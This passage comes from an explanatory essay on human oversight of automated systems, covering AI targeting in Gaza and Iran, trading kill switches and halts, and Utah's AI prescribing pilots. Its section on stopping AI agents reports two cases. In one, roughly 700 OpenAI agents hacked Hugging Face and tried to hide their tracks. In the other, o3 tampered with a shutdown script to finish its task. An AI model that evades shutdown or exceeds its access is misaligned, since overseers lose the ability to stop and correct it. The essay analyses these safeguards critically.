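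If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system has confused with a male militant, but it can't distinguish a militant from a male civilian. Giving officers a minute instead of 20 seconds would have helped only if they used the extra time to look at other evidence.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No public inquiry has established which account is right. The officers' statements are detailed, but outsiders can't check them against the system's records or tell how typical a 20-second review was.

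### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on February 28, 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that the US version ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that Maven helped choose the weapons.

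A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. The militaries had prepared lists beforehand, and many people can review targets at once. Forty-two analysts working around the clock could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day. No figure for the review time in this campaign has been published, and the pace alone doesn't show that it was short.

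On the first morning, a US missile destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, put the death toll between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). It identified 123 of the dead as children.

The school had once been part of a neighboring Iranian naval base. Satellite images showed that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had an outdoor play area by 2017. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on an approved list as a factory. A second said that an arms depot was among the targets in the area, but did not know whether the military had confused the school with the depot.

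A US official told the Associated Press that a US government analyst had identified the school perhaps seven years earlier, but that the information did not reach enough of the intelligence and military staff. The people preparing targets did not know about the school.

The targeting software may also have shown them warnings that the data were old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that officials bypassed, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If this is right, the warnings worked like the soft blocks that Citigroup's trader clicked through. A hard block could have kept each target off the strike list until someone had checked it against recent images.

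Another safeguard, the Pentagon's no-strike lists, had weakened before the war. The lists set limits in advance by naming protected sites such as schools and hospitals, but they can protect only the sites on them. A former official told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped an office's work on updating the lists, and that people in the Pentagon knew they were out of date. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the office was part of a wider effort to reduce civilian harm, which the administration ended in 2025.

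The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us". In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

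Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In US operations, military lawyers review a proposed target and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. It isn't publicly known who approved the school as a target, what that person saw or how long the review took.

AI's part is equally unclear. Maven may have proposed the school, ranked it, or only passed on an entry that people had created years earlier. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed people for feeding Maven outdated data. AI could still have contributed by speeding up the campaign, since three people familiar with the vetting process said older targets might not have been rechecked.

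Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism applies whether or not AI selected the target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, a commander who read the whole file carefully might still have approved the strike if it listed the school as a factory.

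### What explains the outcomes

| Case | Label | What the person could see | Time | If the person did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | In the loop, as an adviser | A satellite warning without radar confirmation | A few minutes | The warning stood |
| Vincennes, 1988 | In the loop | Correct data on some screens, wrong reports from the crew | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The ship held its fire |
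| Tornado, 2003 | In the loop | A track marked as a missile, with no IFF answer | About a minute | The battery held its fire |
| F/A-18, 2003 | On the loop, by Scharre's account | A track marked as a ballistic missile | Probably seconds | The system fired |
| Gaza, from 2023 | In the loop | A name and, reportedly, the person's sex | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | No strike |
| Minab, 2026 | In the loop | Probably an outdated entry for a military site | Unknown | No strike |

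Five of the six cases have the same label, including the one that ended well, so the label doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. The time available to decide doesn't explain it either, since Rogers had about as long as Petrov and made the wrong decision.

Petrov had the advantage of an independent reason to doubt the satellites. Rogers also had good evidence available, but the crew's reports obscured it. The only other check protecting the Tornado crew was IFF, which also failed. At Minab, information that could have prevented the strike existed, but apparently not where the people preparing or approving the target would see it. The approver and the targeting software may have relied on the same bad entry, which would make this a common-cause failure.

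It also matters what happens when the operator does nothing. Inaction would have saved the airliner, the Tornado and the school, but not the F/A-18 if the battery was in automatic mode. The Stark, however, shows why a military can't make holding fire the default everywhere.

These cases are a poor guide to how often human approval works. They are famous because they ended in disaster or nearly did. Crews must also have correctly declined to fire at many airliners, but few people would have heard about those decisions.

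### The case for more automation

The argument for automatic firing is strongest in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, and interceptors hit 90% of the time. The operator can approve only six interceptions, so about 15 missiles get through. A system that fires at all 20 without waiting for approval lets about two through.

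Crews could use automatic mode only when they need it, as a Phalanx crew can, but somebody would still have to recognize a saturation attack in time to switch modes. Limiting automatic fire to missiles would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the software had classified both as missiles. Safe corridors might have done more, since they don't depend on classifying the object correctly.

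The second argument is that a remotely controlled aircraft needs a link to its operator, which an enemy can jam. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that such aircraft also need many people to run them, and that human operators may be too slow for future combat.

ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, agrees in an April 2026 paper that jammed links are the strongest case for removing people from the immediate decision, but says errors are also most dangerous then because nobody can recall the weapon. A drone that has lost its link can return home or keep flying without attacking, but its mission then fails. If it has to attack, its limits on area and time become the main protection.

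ARI also distinguishes older systems from those based on machine learning. Aegis and the Patriot follow rules that people wrote, so engineers can in principle trace why they fired. A model that learned from examples may fail unpredictably in a setting unlike its training data, and its designers may be unable to explain why. This difference is real, but engineers may also lack the data to trace a failure in an older system. The Defense Science Board often did not have enough data to determine the exact causes of the 2003 Patriot incidents.

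The third argument is that automation can reduce human error. The Vincennes case supports it, because the ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude and civilian code. Software that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft with such a code, unless someone gave a specific reason, might have saved the airliner. Automation would then be used to prevent an attack rather than start one, much as hard blocks in trading stop orders.

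Evidence that AI reduces harm when it helps choose targets is much weaker. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI in strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after AI was introduced. AI may not have caused the increase, because the US also relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, and the looser rules alone could have increased the harm.

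Better targeting could reduce civilian deaths per strike but increase the total if it makes many more strikes possible. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but the military carried out four times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would double. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

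ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could get waivers, and defensive systems that must react quickly would be exempt. The rule would make human involvement the default and force the military to justify exceptions. But five seconds is very short. A crew with a median response time of 10 seconds would decide within five seconds only about one time in five. In all the cases above where the decision time is known, people had longer than five seconds, and the officer in Gaza had 20. A rule about what the person must be able to check would probably prevent more mistakes than a minimum time.

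### Nuclear launch decisions

The United States has written human involvement in the use of nuclear weapons into law as well as military policy. In the defense authorization act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It also said that AI should not weaken safeguards in the weapons or in the process for confirming that an order is genuine.

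The word "positive" matters because it means that no missile launches if the people who carry out an order do nothing. The provision states a policy and sets no penalty, whereas the Senate committee's 2026 draft contains an outright ban.

On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and jointly affirmed, for the first time between their governments, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. The Lima statement was not a treaty, did not define human control and set up no way to verify it. Verification would be difficult because an inspector who saw a person at a console would not know what the software behind it could do.

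These commitments cover the decision to launch, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 were errors in the information that reaches the people who decide. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. By the time officers have assessed a warning and reached the president, the president may have ten minutes or less to choose a response. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and the president ordered a launch because of it, a human would still have controlled the decision.

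Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that no system should present an attack as confirmed until two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, have detected it. This would require the kind of independent check that the Americans made in 1979. However, radar detects a missile several minutes later than a satellite does, and a president who fears losing missiles on the ground may be unwilling to wait.

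## Stopping a system that is already running: kill switches and trading halts

A trading firm can disconnect a faulty program while it is still losing money, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Stopping the program requires a signal that it is going wrong, a person or automatic rule with the authority to stop it, and a control that reaches every running copy. The program also needs a safe state to stop in, where doing nothing more causes no further harm. A program that deletes old files has such a state, because the remaining files stay where they are, but an aircraft in flight has to land first.

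### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing program ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

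The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

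In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

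When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. But the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

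Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The new code was not at fault, and removing it exposed Power Peg on those servers too, where further customer orders set it off.

Knight therefore received a signal twice but had no procedure for when staff should disconnect the program. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on this. Without it, people may well prefer a repair to a shutdown, because a shutdown also stops the orders that are working properly, and someone has to take responsibility for that.

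Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The loss probably grew faster as time passed, because the firm had to get rid of shares it had never wanted, and a larger holding usually costs more per share to sell. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the loss grew with the square of the time.

| Time of stop | Loss at an even rate | Saved at an even rate | Loss if it grew with the square of time |
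|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None | $460 million |

Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but a stop after 15 minutes would have saved most of the money under both. The failed repair probably made the later minutes more expensive, which would make an early stop more valuable.

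An automatic rule could have acted much sooner than a person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. A limit that tight might often stop trading for harmless reasons, but even a $200 million limit would have been triggered in about 80 seconds. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

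After the orders stopped, Knight was still at risk because it held billions of dollars of unwanted positions whose value changed with the market. A kill switch can stop a position from growing, but someone still has to close it.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems needed a way to stop erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

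### What a kill switch has to reach

European law requires trading firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. That information could have helped Knight's staff when they were trying to work out where the positions came from.

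A firm may have separate trading systems for shares, bonds and futures. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that the firm can combine switches with procedures instead of joining these systems into one piece of software, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Stopping the firm's trading then depends heavily on the procedures. If carrying out the decision requires phone calls to four desks and one doesn't answer, that desk may still be trading.

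Article 12 covers orders waiting on an exchange, which would have been only part of what Knight needed. If a program's orders trade almost as soon as they arrive, little is left to cancel, and the program can send more a moment later. A useful kill switch must therefore also block new orders, preferably at a point that every order must pass through.

Trading venues provide a second way to stop a firm's orders. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a venue must be able to cancel a member firm's unexecuted orders if the firm can't delete them itself and asks the venue to do it. It must also be able to cancel them when its order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or regulator has suspended trading. The venue's switch is a fairly independent safeguard because it can work when the firm's computers don't, although a cancellation at the firm's request still depends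 on someone there realizing that the firm needs help.

Firms should also have real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading and for breaches of their pre-trade limits, according to the preamble to RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Alerts help only if staff respond to them, and in 2022 Citigroup's staff didn't act on hundreds.

Pressing the switch can also cause harm. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell $50 million of futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. If it cancels all its orders after the purchase but before the sale, a 4% fall costs it $2 million that the futures would have covered. ESMA recommends gradual procedures that limit the risk of disorderly markets. A firm might first stop the suspect algorithm, then the desk that runs it, and then withdraw all its orders. But each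 stage takes time, and Knight was losing about $170,000 a second, assuming it lost money at an even rate.

### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

A firm's kill switch can't do much when the trouble comes from many firms reacting to one another. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published joint findings on the crash on September 30, which the CFTC lists under *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

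Investors were already worried about Greece's debt when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. But fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began passing them among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume called for selling about 2,400 more contracts.

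By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the joint report. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings, including the fund, sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors increasing theirs bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The rule detects cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a cascade, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Prices then stabilized and began to rise.

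CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting traders supply the buying interest the market needed. CME had a stake in that explanation, but the timing supports it, since the fall ended when the pause began. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return rather than by stopping the largest seller. The recovery was incomplete, however. According to FIA, a futures industry association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders remained much lower than before.

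Nobody had to notice the fall or decide to pause the market. The operator in the earlier example, whose median response time was 60 seconds, would act within five seconds only about one time in a thousand. The buyers who returned during the pause were probably mostly programs, or people who were already watching and ready to buy.

The pause applied only to futures, and a second crisis was beginning in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed many of the remaining buyers at once. Some sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids at absurdly low prices that nobody expected to trade at, and some shares sold for a penny. According to the joint report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at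 prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators later concluded that the futures pause had worked well. The committee also warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. A five-second pause can interrupt a chain of automatic orders, but traders need longer to decide how a bank failure or the outbreak of a war affects a share's price.

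### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Because every exchange had to stop, traders couldn't move to another one. But the halt came only after a trade at a bad price, and one mistaken trade could halt an otherwise healthy stock.

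Price bands replaced it in stages from April 2013. Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the last five minutes. During most of the day, the band for such a stock is 5%, so exchanges don't allow trades below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands therefore block a mistaken trade at $60, while a real fall in value leads to a pause and then a new price. Smaller companies' stocks usually have wider bands.

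Even with price bands, Knight would still have needed a way to stop its system. The SEC identified 37 stocks, less than a quarter of the 154 involved, in which Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved more than 10%. Those moves took place over 45 minutes, not five. Knight could lose a great deal of money on a stock without moving its price enough to trigger a halt.

Pausing trading in individual stocks can also disrupt the prices of funds that hold them. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. The price of an exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders buy whichever is cheaper. When some of those shares weren't trading, it was harder to calculate what the fund was worth, and the prices of some funds fell much further than the prices of the shares they held.

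Market-wide halts are for a fall in almost everything. US exchanges compare the S&P 500 with its previous close:

- A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The first two thresholds apply only before 3:25 p.m. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another share index. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point on May 6, so trading was never halted across the whole market.

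The current halts came into use four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each time the index had fallen 7%.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than when trading stopped. This doesn't mean that the halts failed, because they are meant to give investors time to absorb the news, find money to cover their losses and decide what they are willing to pay, and they can't reduce the damage a pandemic does to companies. The market didn't reach the 13% threshold on any of these days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. That is plausible, but some of the group's members operate the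 halts, and nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without them.

China's market-wide rule, which took effect on January 4, 2016, worked much worse. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, going from a 5% loss to a 7% loss within minutes of trading resuming. It reached both again on January 7, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

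The likely mechanism is what economists call the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt causes some of the selling that the halt is meant to stop. An investor who needs cash today and sees the index down 6% may sell immediately for fear that trading will halt at 7%. Each such sale pushes the index closer to the threshold and gives other investors more reason to sell quickly.

The speed of the second fall on both days fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so a market still falling after the pause could easily reach the second. The American thresholds are six points apart, which gives sellers less reason to panic after the first halt. A market-wide halt is probably safer when it doesn't end trading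 for the rest of the day.

### When trading models act alike

Firms that use similar AI models could produce the same kind of rush without a threshold. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react to stress in the same way. If many firms rely on a few underlying models or the same data, one weakness can affect them all. The committee also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

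The committee's first concern is a form of common-cause failure. Suppose ten firms supply most of the buy orders for a stock, and each firm's model withdraws from the market on one day in a hundred. If the models withdraw independently, a given pair of firms will withdraw together on only one day in 10,000. If all ten firms use the same model and it reacts to the same data, all ten will withdraw together on one day in a hundred. Each firm might have tested its own model thoroughly and found its behavior reasonable.

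A firm's kill switch is a poor defense when many firms' models are selling at once, because it stops only that firm's share of the sales. If all the firms use their switches, the buyers disappear too, as they did in individual stocks in 2010. Only an exchange or a regulator can pause the whole market, and it needs enough information to know that the firms' models have something in common.

In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund suggested that authorities and exchanges consider whether AI-driven trading required new or modified volatility controls. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the country's financial regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests. These warnings are mostly about what could happen. The 2010 crash shows that ordinary trading programs can react to one another dangerously, but it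 isn't evidence that AI models will behave more alike than the programs and people they replace. They could behave less alike if firms train them on different data for different purposes.

### Stopping an AI agent and its copies

A stock exchange can pause a market because all trades in it have to pass through systems that follow the same rules. AI agents have no equivalent. An agent may run on one company's computers, use another company's model and change data held by a third. It may also start other agents to do part of the work, and these may keep running after the user closes the window in which they gave the instruction.

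In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Stopping that many agents one by one would be unreliable. If each stop command independently works 99% of the time, about seven of the 700 would keep running, and the chance of stopping them all is less than one in a thousand. At 99.9%, that chance is about one in two. Any agent still running might also start new ones.

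It is better to cut off something that all the agents need, such as the model, the network connection or the access key. Revoking one key can protect a database from 700 agents, even if they keep running. This works only if the agents haven't found another key and the operator knows everything they can reach. Knight failed to keep track of even eight servers that it owned, and the eighth was missing code.

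The agents also need a safe state to stop in. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If someone stops it after 6,000 records, neither database is complete, and a website that reads the old one can't find most of the customers. The agent could instead copy all the records, check them, and then switch the website to the new database in a single step. If someone stopped it before the switch, the old database would still be complete.

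Stopping an AI agent is harder when its task involves other people. If an operator stops an agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has booked the hotel, the traveler is left with a flight and no hotel. Letting the agent finish its current step or write down what remains might help, but that is risky if the current step is the problem. An operator therefore needs both an ordinary stop, which lets the agent reach a safe point, and an emergency stop, which cuts off its access immediately.

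Unlike a faulty trading program such as Knight's, an AI agent may also interfere with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes tampered with a shutdown script so that it could finish its task. In a few runs it did so even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

Microsoft addressed shutdown in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on September 14, 2026. Under the draft, its models must never resist correction or shutdown by authorized people, and users cannot override this rule. A model that breaks the code has failed even if it completes its task, so an agent that avoided shutdown to finish a job would have failed. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft also covers copies and helpers. Any agent to which a model delegates work must be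 at least as tightly restricted and must also honor shutdown instructions.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the Hugging Face hack was "a warning shot" and that Microsoft would use its draft code of conduct to train its models. The draft was open for public comment for six weeks, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code applies only to Microsoft's own models, so its rule about delegated work may be hard to enforce when a model delegates to another company's agent.

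Training a model to accept shutdown is worthwhile because a cooperative agent can stop at a safe point and report which helpers it has started. But a code of conduct is only an instruction, and whatever makes the agent misbehave may also make it ignore an order to stop. The emergency stop therefore has to act on something the agent doesn't control, such as its access key or the computer it runs on.

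## Reviewing and reversing actions afterwards

A person may still be able to review and reverse an action that nobody stopped in time. Suppose the file-clearing program keeps old files in a holding folder for thirty days before erasing them. An administrator who reads the program's log every week can restore any file it shouldn't have removed, but one who reads it every two months will find some mistakes after the files are gone and can only correct the rule for next time. Reversal therefore depends on what the log records, who reads it, and whether they read it before the action becomes permanent.

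### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how far review can replace approval in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a state regulator to relax a rule temporarily for one company. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, then receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription 10 to 15 minutes later.

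An older pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It started with 191 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. In both pilots, physicians' involvement shrinks in stages (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026; Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

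| Physician's role | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each | First 250 patients |
| Reviews every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% a month |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

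Doctronic must log every decision point in its system. It sends the state a monthly report on how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed. It must also report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". This leaves a gap, because a patient who ends up in a hospital may never tell the company that renewed the prescription.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That addressed concerns about the pilot's first stage but not its later ones. The American College of Physicians objects to AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that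 a patient is getting worse. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

Waiting for a physician can also harm patients if they run out of medicine. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that difficulty getting medicine accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking it. He has a product to sell, and Utah did not yet have robust evidence of benefits when it reported on the pilot's first three months.

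### What the reviews can detect

If physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With an error rate p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

| Cases reviewed, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
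| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that reviewers recognize every error. If they catch only 60%, the true error rate could be nearly 5% even when they find no errors in 100 cases.

The target of 95% agreement is even looser. If physicians would disagree with 10% of Nolla's prescriptions in the long run, the company would still have about a 6% chance of five or fewer disagreements in its first 100. Its chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but test cases can't show how real patients will photograph themselves or what they will leave out of a questionnaire.

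Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients was especially weak because it covered 191 drugs. On average, physicians would have seen one or two renewals of each drug before the AI began sending renewals directly. The state has since tightened the rule so that each group of medications moves to direct sending separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

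In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Counting agreement by either the first or a second physician raises the figure to 97%. But the second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could not lower the rate. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative.

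Physicians also considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's other co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might be sensible, but the earlier reviews covered the system before any such change. Unless physicians check a fresh set of cases afterwards, their past agreement is weaker evidence that the new version is safe.

Once Nolla reaches the sampling stage, rare errors will be hard to find. Suppose it issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerously wrong. Physicians reviewing a 10% sample would take ten months on average to come across such an error. If they recognize 60% of the errors they read, finding one would take almost 17 months, which is longer than the pilot. Reviewing every reported side effect should find some of these cases sooner, but only those in which the patient notices and reports a problem.

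Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a software update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong prescription. But by the time a physician reads the sample at the end of the month, about 50 patients will have received a wrong prescription. Reading 25 cases a week would take the same effort, and the first week's sample would have a 72% chance of including one.

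In either case, most of the benefit goes to future patients. The physician can contact the patients in the sample, and the company can search its logs for others with the same problem, but some will already have used the medicine. This is usually tolerable with an acne cream, because irritation tends to fade when the patient stops using it. But Doctronic's list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a wrong renewal of either could cause a serious bleed before anyone reads the log.

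The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is more reluctant to test AI where a mistake would be more serious or harder to reverse. By that principle, physicians should probably keep approving renewals of blood thinners for longer than renewals of allergy pills. The new rule on medication groups would allow this if the state sets stricter targets for the riskier groups.

Patients who are harmed can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical harm from its AI. Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later stages that physician may not have seen it before it was sent. Some injuries cannot be reversed, but liability may compensate the patient and gives companies a reason to be careful.

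### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

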